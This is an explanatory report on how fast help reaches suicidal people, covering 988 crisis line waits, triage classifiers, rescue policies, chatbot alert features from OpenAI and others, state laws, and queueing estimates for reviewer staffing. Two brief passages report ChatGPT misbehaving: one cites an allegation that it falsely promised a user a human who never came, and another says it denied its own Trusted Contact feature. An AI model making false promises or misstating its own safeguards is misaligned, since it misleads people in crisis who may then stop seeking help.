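In July 2026, local 988 centres received about 500,000 calls and answered 86% of them, according to 988 Lifeline's *In-State KPI Report July 2026* (2026). Another 9% disconnected before anyone answered, and about 5% went to a national backup centre. Average waits ranged from 1.5 to 49 seconds across states and territories.

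These averages leave out some of the waiting time. They cover only people who reached a counsellor, so they exclude the 23% of chats that disconnected. Some of those users may have changed their minds or lost their connection. Timing also starts only after a caller chooses a service from a menu or a chat user fills in a short survey. If no local counsellor answers a call within about two minutes, or a text or chat within about five, the system passes it to a backup centre.

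How long texters wait for a reply depends heavily on how many people are texting. In June 2024 the number of texts rose by 42% from the month before, and the average wait rose from just under four minutes to almost thirteen. Text conversations also take counsellors much longer than calls. GAO reports that some states don't staff their text and chat services around the clock.

The Veterans Crisis Line, a separate US service for veterans and service members, answers texts much faster. GAO's *National Crisis and Support Hotlines* (2026) gives average waits of 8.6 seconds for calls and 27 seconds for texts in the year to September 2025. The service has more than 1,100 responders for about 1.3 million contacts a year. Among 988 centres, 71% of those that responded to a government survey reported staffing problems, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline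 Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026).

Crisis lines in other countries differ in who answers and when. In France, nurses and psychologists answer the national 3114 line under a senior psychiatrist's supervision. *The 3114* describes how the line works closely with emergency services, which can send a rescue team to a caller in immediate danger. Lebanon's national helpline was open 18.5 hours a day when researchers studied it, according to *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*. Someone who called just after it closed would have had to wait five and a half hours.

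Suppose Joanne, the invented chatbot user, is in the United States and contacts 988 at 12:25, when she has decided to attempt suicide. With the average waits of September 2025, a counsellor would answer a call before 12:26, a chat at about 12:30 and a text at about 12:34, three minutes after her last message to the chatbot.

### Moving urgent messages up the queue

If counsellors answer messages in the order they arrive, a person in immediate danger may wait behind people who are not. For example, if 20 people are waiting and a counsellor becomes free every minute, the last person waits 20 minutes. Moving that person to the front cuts their wait to one minute and adds one minute to everyone else's.

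Crisis Text Line, the US text service, built software with two classifiers, one for suicide risk and one for self-harm in progress. Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023), in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, report that machine learning cut the service's median wait for high-risk texters from 8 minutes to 3. The longest quarter of their waits exceeded 35 minutes before the change and 11 minutes after it.

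The classifiers found 89% of their target messages. A high-risk texter the software misses will wait longer than before, because other people move ahead in the queue. Reordering also adds no counsellors, so it helps least when most people waiting are in danger.

Swaminathan and colleagues built a similar detector for Cerebral, a US company that provides mental health care online. Most patients use Cerebral's chat to write to their care team about everyday matters such as appointments and medication, but some also write there during a crisis. Before the detector, the company took more than nine hours on average to respond to chat messages.

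The detector first checks whether a message contains any of 275 words and phrases that are common in crisis messages. If it does, a statistical model estimates from the wording how likely it is that the message signals a crisis. A script ran this check every ten minutes and posted the likely crisis messages to a Slack channel, where crisis specialists reviewed them. The definition of a crisis covered suicidal thoughts, self-injury, domestic violence and thoughts of killing someone else.

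In October 2022 the researchers tested the detector on 102,471 messages from 32,803 patients. Roughly one message in 180 came from a patient in a real crisis. The detector caught 97.5% of these messages, and about two-thirds of its flags were correct. That works out at about 27 flags a day, nine of them false, which a team of specialists could manage.

The median time from a patient's message to a specialist's review was between 8 and 13 minutes, depending on the day. The software took 8 to 11 minutes to flag a message, and specialists typically dealt with the flag within another minute. The software checked messages every ten minutes, so a message waited five minutes on average for the next check. Checking every minute would have saved four or five minutes without extra staff.

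The improvement from nine hours to about ten minutes is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The nine-hour figure is an average, which a few messages left overnight can raise a lot, while the ten-minute figure is a median, which such messages barely affect. The measured time also ended when a specialist marked the flag as right or wrong, which may have been before anyone contacted the patient. Swaminathan and colleagues didn't measure whether faster review led to fewer attempts or hospital visits.

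The detector may also have missed more crises than the researchers counted, because they counted a miss only if staff noticed the message and reported it in the usual way. Some of the known misses contained phrases that weren't on the filter's list, such as "tired of being alive". Joanne's first hint, that it would be easier not to be here any more, is similar.

Cerebral's team decided that missing a crisis was 20 times as bad as raising a false alarm. By that ratio, a flag is worthwhile whenever the chance of a crisis is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. The team's detector used a lower cut-off of 1%, which made sense because each flag led only to a quick review by a specialist, who could dismiss it before anyone contacted the patient.

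### From assessment to active rescue

A counsellor who reaches Joanne at 12:26 has to find out quickly whether she means to act tonight, whether she has a plan and something at hand to carry it out, and whether she has already done anything. The answers determine whether there is time to talk. In quality checks at the Veterans Crisis Line, trained responders fell short on screening for a suicidal plan or intent in 5% of the conversations reviewed.

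988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Policy for Helping Callers at Imminent Risk of Suicide* (2016) is based on two ideas, active engagement and active rescue. Active engagement means working with callers to find a way of staying safe that they will accept. The counsellor might ask them to put distance between themselves and a means of suicide, involve a friend or relative, write a safety plan, or agree to a follow-up call.

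Vibrant, the non-profit that administers the 988 Lifeline, explains in *Why might the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline utilize any sort of intervention* (2022) that counsellors should contact emergency services (active rescue) only if harm is imminent or already happening and they can't agree with the caller on a less invasive plan.

The Lifeline introduced this policy after research published in 2007 found serious gaps. *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2016) summarises two of those studies. In one, centres started an emergency rescue for 37.9% of callers who had taken some action to kill themselves just before calling. In the other, Mishara and colleagues monitored 33 calls with a suicide attempt in progress. Emergency services were known to be on their way in six calls, the caller changed their mind in eight, and the researchers observed nothing that reduced the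 danger in the remaining 19.

For their 2016 study, Gould, Lake and colleagues collected reports from 132 counsellors at eight centres on 491 calls in which the counsellors had judged someone to be at imminent risk. In 76.4% of the calls, the counsellor got the caller to cooperate in staying safe. In 24.6%, the counsellor sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation. According to a presentation on the National Academies website, counsellors sent emergency services with the caller's cooperation in another 19.1%.

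If the two groups don't overlap, counsellors therefore sent emergency services in about 44% of these calls. Most people whom counsellors considered in immediate danger were still willing to work on a plan. Their cooperation matters because unwanted police visits can do lasting harm, and an agreed step, such as waking a flatmate, can take effect before an ambulance arrives.

The counsellors wrote these reports themselves, and a caller might have described the same conversation as less cooperative. Vibrant's *Imminent Risk Data White Paper* (2024) warns that centres collect and report data on active rescue differently, which makes it hard to know how often the network as a whole sends emergency services.

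Friends and relatives can use the Lifeline too. Gould, Lake and colleagues, in *Third-party callers to the national suicide prevention lifeline*, studied 172 calls about another person at imminent risk, most often a relative or friend of the caller. If Joanne's sister received a worrying message, she could call 988 herself. But unless she knew where Joanne was, she and the counsellor would still have to find her.

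### Whether the conversation helps

People generally seem less suicidal after talking to a crisis line. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* found nine studies of telephone lines, and all of them reported a fall in suicidal distress. Three of the studies were about the Lifeline before it became 988.

Many people may not improve during the call, even though scores fall on average. *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved* describes the effects of helplines as generally small. It cites a study by Mishara and colleagues in which suicidal urgency fell in only 16% of users, stayed the same in 76% and seemed to get worse in 8%. Some of the 76% may have had little urgency to begin with, so their scores could hardly have fallen.

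Callers are more positive. SAMHSA researchers spoke to 437 adults who had used the Lifeline, and Pew Charitable Trusts reports that 88% said the contact had stopped them from engaging in suicidal behaviour. *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* (Gould, 2025) cites interviews with 155 Veterans Crisis Line users, in which nearly 83% of the suicidal callers said the line had helped stop them from killing themselves.

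These interviews leave out people who died and people who didn't want to talk to a researcher, who probably include some of the least satisfied callers. The interviews also had no comparison group of people in a similar state who didn't call. High intent often fades within a few hours, and people may call when they feel worst, so some would have improved without help. This is less likely to explain improvement during a 14-minute call than during a text conversation of nearly an hour.

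Pew cites a study which found that between July 2022, when 988 began, and December 2024, there were 4,372 fewer suicide deaths among people aged 15 to 34 than expected from earlier trends, a difference of 11%. The reductions were larger in the ten states where calls to 988 had grown most. This pattern is consistent with an effective crisis line, but those states may have expanded other mental health services at the same time.

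### Finding the person and getting there

An active rescue needs an address, and crisis lines often don't have one. Mobile networks send 988 a caller's approximate location, which is enough to choose a local centre but doesn't identify a building. For texts, the Lifeline uses the area code of the phone number, which may belong to a state the person left years ago. For chats, it uses the zip code the person typed into the survey.

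The largest US mobile networks must start sending approximate locations with texts by April 2027, and smaller ones by October 2028. This will help connect texters with a nearby centre, but the counsellor will still have to ask where they are.

Asking for someone's location takes longer by text than by phone. On a call, a counsellor can ask for an address, notice a hesitation and try again within seconds. If a texter takes three minutes to answer each message, two questions take six minutes. Someone who suspects that an ambulance will follow may also refuse to answer or stop writing. *Challenges and recommendations for mental health providers during the COVID-19 pandemic*, an account of a Chinese university's hotline, points out that people in a crisis have little patience for such questions. Therapists usually collect an emergency contact before treatment begins, but a hotline cannot. Rules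 on tracing a mobile phone also vary between countries.

The counsellor may also be far away. In September 2025, about half of all texts to 988 went to national backup centres, but only 4% of calls did. Counsellors there know less about the services near the person, including whether a mobile crisis team is available. These teams of crisis workers go to the person and can often take the place of the police. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) reports that 34 states had mobile crisis teams statewide in 2024. In the other states, whether a team can come depends on where the person lives.

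The time these responders take to reach someone is much harder to establish. SAMHSA's national statistics cover the number of contacts, the share answered, the wait and the length of the conversation, but not when a team or an ambulance arrived. Richard McKeon, a former SAMHSA adviser who helped set up 988, told Pew that centres need data on what happens after a call, text or chat.

### A number, a button or a handoff

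A chatbot can connect a person with a crisis line in several ways, and each leaves the person with a different amount to do.

| Connection | What the person has to do | Where the connection can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed number | Decide to call, leave the chat, dial, choose a service and wait | Before dialling, or while waiting (10% of calls) |
| One-tap connection | Decide to tap, choose a service and wait | Before tapping, or while waiting (10% of calls, 5% of texts, 23% of chats) |
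| Warm handoff | Agree to it and keep talking | If the person refuses, stops replying or leaves before the counsellor joins |

The percentages are the 988 figures for September 2025. They cover only contacts that the system routed to a centre. They therefore exclude everyone who saw a crisis line's number but never used it, which may well be the stage where the most people drop out.

Reducing the number of people who disconnect while waiting for a crisis chat can matter as much as persuading more people to try it. Suppose 100 people see a link to a crisis chat and 50 click it. If 23% of those disconnect while waiting, 38 or 39 reach a counsellor. If a better link persuaded 60 people to click, 46 would reach one. Keeping the original link but cutting disconnections to 5% would raise the number to 47 or 48.

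Some people turn down a next step even when a counsellor offers it. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, covers a study of 646 calls to the Veterans Crisis Line. In 84% of the calls, the responder resolved the problem during the call or referred the caller to a local health care provider. The other 16% ended with the problem unresolved or the caller declining a referral. These figures don't show how many callers used their referral. Accepting a referral, which usually leads to care days later, is also a different decision from tapping a button in the middle of a crisis.

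Fewer people should drop out during a warm handoff, because they would always be talking to either the chatbot or a counsellor. The chatbot would stay in the conversation until the counsellor had introduced themselves and, with permission, could pass on a short summary so that the person didn't have to start again. In September 2025 the average wait for a text counsellor was nine minutes, so the chatbot would have to keep the person talking for that long. The design is reasonable, but the figures on queues and referrals can't show how many more people would reach a counsellor. A trial would have to compare it with showing people the crisis line's number and count how many in each group reached a counsellor.

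The chatbot also has to be honest about the wait. Zane Shamblin's parents allege that ChatGPT promised him a human who never came. Such a false promise could be worse than just giving a phone number, because a person who believes help is coming may stop looking for it.

### Contact after an attempt

The best evidence that live remote contact prevents suicidal behaviour mostly concerns the period after emergency care. *Challenges in Synthesising the Effects of Synchronous Remote-based Interventions on Suicidal Behaviours* (Comendador, Jiménez-Villamizar and colleagues) reviews 26 studies of telephone calls, video sessions and other real-time contact, 18 of them randomised trials. In 23 of the studies, the participants were patients who had left an emergency department after suicidal behaviour.

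The pooled odds ratio for another suicide attempt was 0.75, with a plausible range of 0.62 to 0.90. If 15 in 100 patients would otherwise make another attempt, a ratio of 0.75 means about 12 would. For deaths by suicide the ratio was 0.37, but deaths were rare and the range was wide, from 0.18 to 0.77. The review did not confirm any effect on suicidal thoughts.

Comendador and colleagues advise caution because the results varied considerably between studies. Eleven of the 26 studies also combined remote contact with other kinds of help, so the calls may not explain all of the benefit. The patients had already survived a crisis, and the hospital knew who they were. Only one study recruited people who had called a helpline. The findings are a good reason for a crisis line to call Joanne again the next day and in the following weeks, but they can't show whether a conversation at 12:26 would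 prevent an attempt that night.

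## How do chatbot companies pass an alert to a person, and how long does it take?

When software flags a ChatGPT conversation and trained reviewers judge it serious, OpenAI can alert a teenager's parent or a contact whom an adult user has named in advance. OpenAI aims to review adults' cases in under one hour. According to a news report from the launch of the feature for teenagers, parents could expect to hear within hours of a flag. Neither figure is a measured delay, and both exclude the time before the flag and the time until somebody reads the notice.

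### Alerts to parents

OpenAI launched its parental alerts in September 2025, a month after Adam Raine's parents sued the company. According to OpenAI's help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, each teenager can link their account to only one parent or guardian. The alerts are on by default, but they can take up to a few hours to start working after the accounts are linked. A parent who becomes worried and links the accounts one evening may therefore get no alerts that night.

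OpenAI sends the alerts by email, text message and push notification unless the parent has opted out, according to the Swedish edition of its launch announcement, *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025). Each alert briefly describes the type of concern but leaves out the conversation, so a parent may not be able to tell whether the teenager had a passing thought or a plan for that night.

The estimate of hours in Hembree's *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death* dates from the launch, and OpenAI may have become faster since. But the reviewers also have more to read. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of default protections for users aged 13 to 17, and announced alerts about disordered eating, which the reviewers also check. Unless the team has grown to match, cases involving suicide will wait longer.

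If a teenager unlinks their account from a parent's, the alerts end. OpenAI tells the parent when this happens, and that message may be the only warning the parent gets. In Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work*, Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth wellbeing, said the company wanted to balance teenagers' privacy against giving parents enough information to act.

### Do the parental alerts arrive?

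In an independent test in 2026 for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers posing as teenagers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts newly linked to parents' accounts. None of these conversations triggered an alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports two alerts in total. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that had advised OpenAI on the parental controls and called them a good starting point in 2025.

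The institute suggests that the alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is. OpenAI spokesperson Eric Porterfield disputed the test in NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), saying that linked accounts take several hours to activate and that the testers hadn't waited long enough. Tom Siegel, who led the research, replied that several of the accounts were past that period and still produced no alerts.

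An account with weeks of history has also had time to activate, so either explanation could explain the difference between old and new accounts. Siegel's reply supports his explanation, but how strongly depends on how many accounts "several" means and what the testers wrote on them. A better test would be to link new accounts, wait two days and then send the same messages.

Reviewers may also have prevented some alerts by dismissing conversations that the software had flagged, perhaps because a scripted message didn't sound like a real teenager. Testers outside the company can't tell these dismissals from conversations the software missed. Testers can also send many prompts from one account, and a single alert may cover several of them, so two alerts from 450 prompts don't mean that the system misses more than 99% of crises.

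If the institute is right about history, the alerts suit a crisis that builds up over months, as Raine's family describes his, but would tend to miss a teenager who first writes about suicide on the most dangerous night.

Parents can't receive alerts about a teenager whose account ChatGPT treats as an adult's. OpenAI uses software to estimate users' ages, but the institute's testers found that it doesn't always move an account to the teen version. They registered some accounts as adults, used them for many days and told ChatGPT they were 13, and those accounts never switched.

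### What the one-hour aim covers

OpenAI launched Trusted Contact, its alert feature for adults, in May 2026. The company says it strives to review each notice in under one hour, but that target covers only one of the five steps in passing an alert to a person.

| Step | Time OpenAI gives | What can lengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| The contact accepts the invitation | Up to one week | The contact ignores it, declines or is too young |
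| Software flags a conversation | None | The person hints, or reveals the danger slowly |
| Reviewers decide | Aim of under one hour | Many flags at once, or few staff at night |
| The contact sees the notice | None | Sleep, work or a silenced phone |
| The contact reaches the person | None | Distance, or no answer |

OpenAI acknowledges that some risk becomes clear only over time, so it is hard to say how long the second step could take. Suppose software flags the explicit message from Joanne, the invented user, at 12:10 and the review takes the full hour. The notice goes to her sister at 1:10. If her sister is asleep with her phone on silent and wakes at 7:00, she reads it five hours and 50 minutes after it arrived. If the software had flagged Joanne's first hint at 11:52, the notice would have gone out 18 minutes earlier, but her sister would still have read it at 7:00.

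OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* lists only email, text message, WhatsApp and in-app notification as ways to alert a contact. It doesn't list phone calls, which might wake a sleeping contact. Users must provide the contact's email address, but the phone number is optional, so some contacts will get only an email. Gaggle, which monitors American students' accounts, phones schools about its most urgent alerts.

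The alert's wording may not convey urgency either. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend*, the first message says that the user may be going through a difficult time and encourages the contact to check in. The contact has to open further details to learn that the user discussed suicide. A sample notice on the help page mentions suicide in its first sentence, but contacts may see this text only after opening the message. The sample also tells contacts that they aren't responsible for keeping the person safe, and that they should call emergency services or a helpline if they are worried about immediate safety.

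That advice is considerate towards the contact, who is usually not trained for this. But it also means that a contact who has just woken up has to judge the danger without seeing what the person wrote. The quickest way to find out is to phone the person, and if nobody answers, the contact has little other information.

According to the help page, reviewers read a conversation only after ChatGPT has warned the user that it may notify the contact. For some users the warning will be the most useful part of the feature, because it arrives at once and may lead them to write to the contact themselves, but others may stop typing. Users can also remove their contact at any time, so someone who doesn't want a relative to know may be able to do this before the notice goes out.

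OpenAI aims for under one hour, and how often it meets that aim will depend partly on how many people use the feature. OpenAI's figures imply that about 1.35 million users a week write about suicidal planning or intent. If 1% of them had a trusted contact and each produced one case for review, there would be 13,500 cases a week, or about 80 an hour. At five minutes a case, that would require seven reviewers working around the clock. If 10% had a contact, it would require 67. These inputs are guesses, and software may send reviewers only the most serious cases. But OpenAI describes the team as small, and if uptake grows faster than the team, waits will lengthen first at the busiest hours.

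### Who has named a contact

In September 2026 OpenAI told NPR that its Trusted Contact feature had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. Rhitu Chatterjee reported in NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) that she, her editor and several other users had never seen ChatGPT mention the feature. A colleague who opened a new account saw no mention of it either. When she asked about it, ChatGPT suggested she was thinking of another app.

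If an adult has not named a contact, OpenAI has nobody to alert, and apparently nobody reviews the conversation through this feature either, because the help page describes human review only as a step towards notifying a contact. The feature is also unavailable on business and education accounts. In September it did not work in voice conversations, though OpenAI said it was working on that.

OpenAI's spokesperson said ChatGPT may suggest setting up a contact when a user seems suicidal and very distressed. That is late to start, because the contact still has to see the invitation, read about the role and accept before the feature works. The invitation itself could help if it prompts a friend to call and ask what is wrong, but it explains the role and doesn't report a crisis.

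Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before any emergency. Ursula Whiteside, whose interviews with survivors describe how attention narrows in the last minutes, tried the sign-up and found it simple, but thought she might have struggled with it if she had been very upset. People in her organisation's peer support groups had asked for a feature like this that they could set up while they were thinking clearly.

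Those people already talk to others about suicide. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, said that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden on others, and she doubted that a chatbot could overcome their reluctance to involve someone. If she is right, many people who have told nobody else are among the least likely to name a contact.

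### Other companies and services

Claude's automatic response ends with a helpline banner. Smaller services that employ crisis or clinical staff work differently, and some have published measured times. The table compares the routes described so far.

| Service | Who checks or receives the alert | Time |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, teenagers | Reviewers, then one linked parent | Hours, as expected in 2025 |
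| ChatGPT, adults | Reviewers, then one named adult | Aim of under one hour for the review |
| Claude | Nobody outside the chat; the user sees a helpline banner | During the conversation |
| Alongside, a chatbot for schools | School staff; a clinician also reads chats in which a student denies a risk | Within 24 hours for the clinician |
| Cerebral, an online care company, in 2022 | Its own crisis specialists | Median of 8 to 13 minutes from message to review |
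| Supportiv, a group chat service | A moderator already in the chat | 71 seconds on average from flag to a question about suicide |

The times measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the services. Still, the two fastest services had staff on duty to respond, who could speak to the person themselves or bring in colleagues who could. Cerebral's specialists also had only about 27 flags a day to read. A general chatbot with hundreds of millions of users has no such staff in the conversation, so OpenAI relies on someone the user already knows.

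In August 2025 OpenAI was also considering a network of licensed professionals whom people could reach through ChatGPT before a crisis became acute, though it warned that this would take time. With such a network, people would not have to wait for a relative to wake up, provided a professional was available at that hour.

Character.AI, an app in which people talk to fictional characters, introduced parental controls in March 2025 that Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) described as similar to those OpenAI was planning. But parental controls can limit hours or content without telling a parent that a child is suicidal. Anthropic offers neither teen accounts nor parental controls because its terms don't allow users under 18, according to *Report Finds That Leading Chatbots Are a Disaster for Teens*. If a 16-year-old uses Claude anyway, the company has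 no linked parent to contact.

### Police and emergency services

OpenAI's statements about calling the authorities have changed several times for teenagers and very little for adults. In August 2025, the company was not referring self-harm cases to police, for privacy reasons. The following month, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it "may be reasonable" to notify the authorities when a young person talks about suicide and the company can't reach the parents (ConsumerAffairs, *ChatGPT may alert authorities when it detects suicidal thoughts in minors*). OpenAI also said more firmly that September that if it tried and failed to reach the parents, it "will contact the authorities in case of imminent harm" (*ChatGPT will now contact police if it detects “imminent harm” from user*).

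OpenAI was more cautious when it announced the launch of parental controls on 29 September. It had not decided when it would contact emergency services, but gave the example of an imminent threat to life when no parent is available. On its current help page for parents, OpenAI does not mention contacting emergency services itself, and tells parents to contact their local services if they believe a teenager is in immediate danger.

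A rule that companies contact parents first must also say when an attempt to reach them has failed. An unread email sent at 1 am might count as a failed attempt after ten minutes or only the next morning, and that choice could add hours to the response. A parent who hasn't replied may also have seen the message and be driving home.

For adults, OpenAI's April 2026 statement still described police referrals only for credible threats to other people. Reviewers assess those threats against structured criteria before any referral.

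OpenAI has begun to regularly report potential violence to law enforcement. It made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). OpenAI did not say how many led to an arrest or how the total compared with earlier quarters. In one case OpenAI cited, the FBI passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice, and police arrested a man accused of discussing plans to kill his son. He denies guilt. The conversations had gone on for two months, and the published account doesn't give the time between OpenAI's report and the arrest. An alert about a suicidal person abroad might also have to pass through two governments.

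If OpenAI applied this route to suicide and told the police about only one in 1,000 of the roughly 1.35 million users a week who write about suicidal planning or intent, it would make about 17,500 referrals in a quarter, nearly 90 times as many as it made for violence. Beyond OpenAI's privacy argument, another reason for caution is that many of these referrals would concern people who were not about to attempt suicide, and some people describe lasting harm from an unwanted police visit. But without any such route, no one at the company can send help to an adult who has named no contact and won't call a crisis line.

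Outsiders may learn more in early 2027, when OpenAI plans to publish the first of its twice-yearly Community Safety Reports. It will cover violence and other safety issues from July to December 2026. Rijo notes that the company has not listed the figures it will include. The useful ones here would be the median review time for self-harm cases, the longest waits, and the number of notices sent after an attempt.

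### What the law requires

California and New York have passed laws about companion chatbots, which hold humanlike conversations and can meet a person's social needs. In August 2025, while California's Senate Bill 243 was before the legislature, the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT pulled teen into a ‘dark and hopeless place’* reported that it would require companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including showing them suicide prevention resources. The bill's sponsor, Senator Steve Padilla, said it would apply to chatbots from OpenAI and Meta. The governor signed it in October, and it took effect in January 2026.

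New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and to refer the user to a crisis service when they detect either. Moen (2026), in *What AI Chatbots Get Wrong in a Crisis*, a guide from the maker of a mental health app, says that two state laws require a crisis protocol.

Both laws mainly require a company to refer the user to help, which it can do with an automated helpline banner. ChatGPT and Claude both show one. Parental alerts and Trusted Contact go further by involving a reviewer and a person outside the conversation.

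New York's rule ties the referral to detection, so a banner that appears a second after the software flags a message would be prompt, even if the person had been hinting at suicide for an hour. Whether the detection came soon enough depends on what counts as "reasonable efforts", which a court would have to decide case by case.

A deadline that started at the first sign of a crisis would cover the whole delay, but it would be hard to enforce because even clinicians often disagree about which message that is. A deadline for human review would be easier to check, because a regulator could ask for the company's records of when the software flagged a conversation and when a reviewer made a decision. But it could encourage a company to send fewer conversations for review, so the regulator would also need to know how many flags the software raised and how many nobody read.

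From July 2027, California's law will require companies to tell the state each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. The count will show whether referrals are common, but not how quickly they were made.

Axios pointed out in 2025 that ChatGPT was not bound by the mandatory reporting rules that require human therapists to tell the authorities about a danger in some situations. But in August 2025, California's attorney general and 44 others told 12 companies, including OpenAI, that they would hold them accountable if their products exposed children to harmful content. That threat gives the companies a reason to act on warning signs, but the companies still decide whom to tell and how fast.

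## Do the delays fit inside the time available?

An alert that passes through a review team to a friend or relative may take more than an hour to lead to a phone call. That is too slow for a crisis that lasts ten minutes but can be fast enough for one that lasts two hours. When someone discloses risk over several weeks, an hour makes little difference, and the result depends on whether anyone acts on the alert.

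### Adding up the delays

Help from a contact arrives in time only if

D + Q + R + N + A < W

- D is the detection delay, from the first sign of a crisis to the software's flag.
- Q is the time the flag waits in a queue before a reviewer opens it.
- R is the time the reviewer takes to decide.
- N is the time until the contact reads the notice.
- A is the time the contact then takes to reach the person.
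- W is the intervention window, from the first sign that others could detect to the attempt.

OpenAI has published no measured values for these delays, so this example combines its stated aim for reviews with assumptions.

| Delay | Value | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| D | 6 minutes | Assumed: the flag comes two messages late, and the person writes every three minutes |
| Q + R | 60 minutes | The upper end of OpenAI's aim of under one hour |
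| N | 10 minutes | Assumed: the contact is awake and has a phone nearby |
| A | 5 minutes | Assumed: the contact phones and the person answers |
| Total | 81 minutes | |

The total delay is shorter if a trained person is already in the chat, because nobody has to read a notice or locate the person at risk. At Supportiv, the group chat service, moderators asked about suicide an average of 71 seconds after the software's flag. With the same six-minute detection delay, that question would come about seven minutes after the first sign.

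### Ten minutes, two hours and three weeks

If the window is ten minutes, the alert to a contact arrives 71 minutes too late. Even an instant review wouldn't close that gap, because detection, reading the notice and phoning would take 21 minutes. A moderator already in the chat would have just under three minutes left after asking the first question. The chatbot could reply about four times in those ten minutes if the person wrote every three minutes.

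The time available is sometimes even shorter. Deisenhammer and colleagues cite a study of young Chinese women in which 11% had acted within a minute of first considering self-harm, too quickly for anyone outside the conversation to respond.

If the window is two hours, the contact's call comes 39 minutes before it closes. If the other delays stay the same, the contact could take up to 49 minutes to read the notice and still call in time. If the person doesn't answer the phone, a contact who read the notice after ten minutes could travel for up to 44 minutes and still arrive in time. A contact who sleeps until morning will miss the window no matter how quickly the reviewers work.

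With a window of three weeks, even a review that took a full day would leave 20 days. Speed then matters much less than recognising the pattern across conversations, persuading the person to accept help and keeping in touch. But any acute episode in those weeks has its own short window. A call from a sister in the first week may help a great deal, but the person may still have nobody watching over them during an acute episode in the third.

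### What a one-hour review could have done

The three windows above are invented. For comparison, Kattimani and colleagues found in their study of about 320 people in India that a quarter of the suicidal processes lasted five minutes or less, half lasted 30 minutes or less, and 23.5% lasted more than two hours.

If each of these people had written to a chatbot at their first suicidal thought and software had flagged the message at once, a review that took the full hour would have ended too late for more than half of them. It would have ended in time for at least the 23.5% whose process lasted more than two hours. The published quartiles don't show how many of the rest had between one and two hours.

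Help takes longer to arrive than the review takes to finish. With the assumed delays for detection, reading and phoning, it takes 81 minutes, which is still fast enough for everyone in the slowest group. To reach someone with the median time of 30 minutes in time, the queue and the review together would have to take less than nine minutes.

The real results may be worse, because people rarely write when they first think of suicide. Someone whose suicidal process lasts two hours must give a detectable sign within the first 39 minutes for the 81-minute route to work. Others never write at all, just as most of the Innsbruck patients never told anyone they wished to die.

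The delays may also fit more easily than this, because the chance to intervene can come before the suicidal process starts. Kattimani and colleagues timed a single suicidal process, but a person may have revealed the risk in earlier conversations. If Joanne, the invented chatbot user, had mentioned suicidal thoughts after her break-up three weeks earlier, her sister could have known before Sunday night. Reviews may also finish well within the hour.

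### How many reviewers it would take

About 1.35 million ChatGPT users a week write explicitly about suicidal planning or intent, if OpenAI's estimated rate applies to its current number of users. A week has 10,080 minutes, so that is about 134 people a minute. The average number of reviewers at work is the number of new cases per minute multiplied by the minutes each case takes:

134 × 10 = 1,340

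A ten-minute review of each person would therefore require about 1,340 reviewers on duty at all times. To cover all 168 hours of the week with 40-hour shifts per employee, the company would need about 5,600 employees, before allowing for holidays or sickness. The Veterans Crisis Line has more than 1,100 responders and handles about as many contacts in a year as the number of ChatGPT users who write about suicidal plans or intent in a week.

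The ten-minute figure is an assumption, and the total leaves out false alarms. In *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support*, moderators at Supportiv agreed with 46% of the software's flags. At that rate, finding most of the 1.35 million people would more than double the number of cases to read. The share of correct flags would probably be lower on ChatGPT, where most people are not looking for emotional support.

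A company could instead have people review only the most urgent cases. If software sent them one case in 100, about 13 reviewers could handle the average workload. But the company would then depend on the software to identify the most urgent cases, and users in the other 99 would get only the automated response.

### Why queues grow so suddenly

A team with exactly enough reviewers for the average workload will fall behind. Cases arrive unevenly and some take longer than others, so a queue builds up in busy periods, and time that reviewers spend waiting in quiet periods can't be recovered. Green, in *Queueing Theory and Modeling*, sets out the standard model for such systems, which the Danish telephone network first used to decide how many lines it needed. If λ is the number of new cases per minute, s the number of reviewers and μ the number of cases each reviewer can finish per minute, then

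Share of time reviewers are busy: ρ = λ ÷ (s × μ)

Average wait = chance of having to wait ÷ ((1 − ρ) × s × μ)

As ρ approaches 1, the second fraction's denominator approaches zero and the wait grows without limit. The table applies the model to reviews that average ten minutes.

| Share of time reviewers are busy | Average wait with 5 reviewers | Average wait with 50 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.5 minutes | 5 seconds |
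| 90% | 15 minutes | 44 seconds |
| 95% | 35 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| 99% | 3 hours 15 minutes | 18 minutes |

Five reviewers can finish at most 30 cases an hour. At 27 cases an hour they are busy 90% of the time, and the average wait is 15 minutes. Adding fewer than three cases an hour can eventually push the average wait past three hours. A manager who tracked only how busy the reviewers were might see little change.

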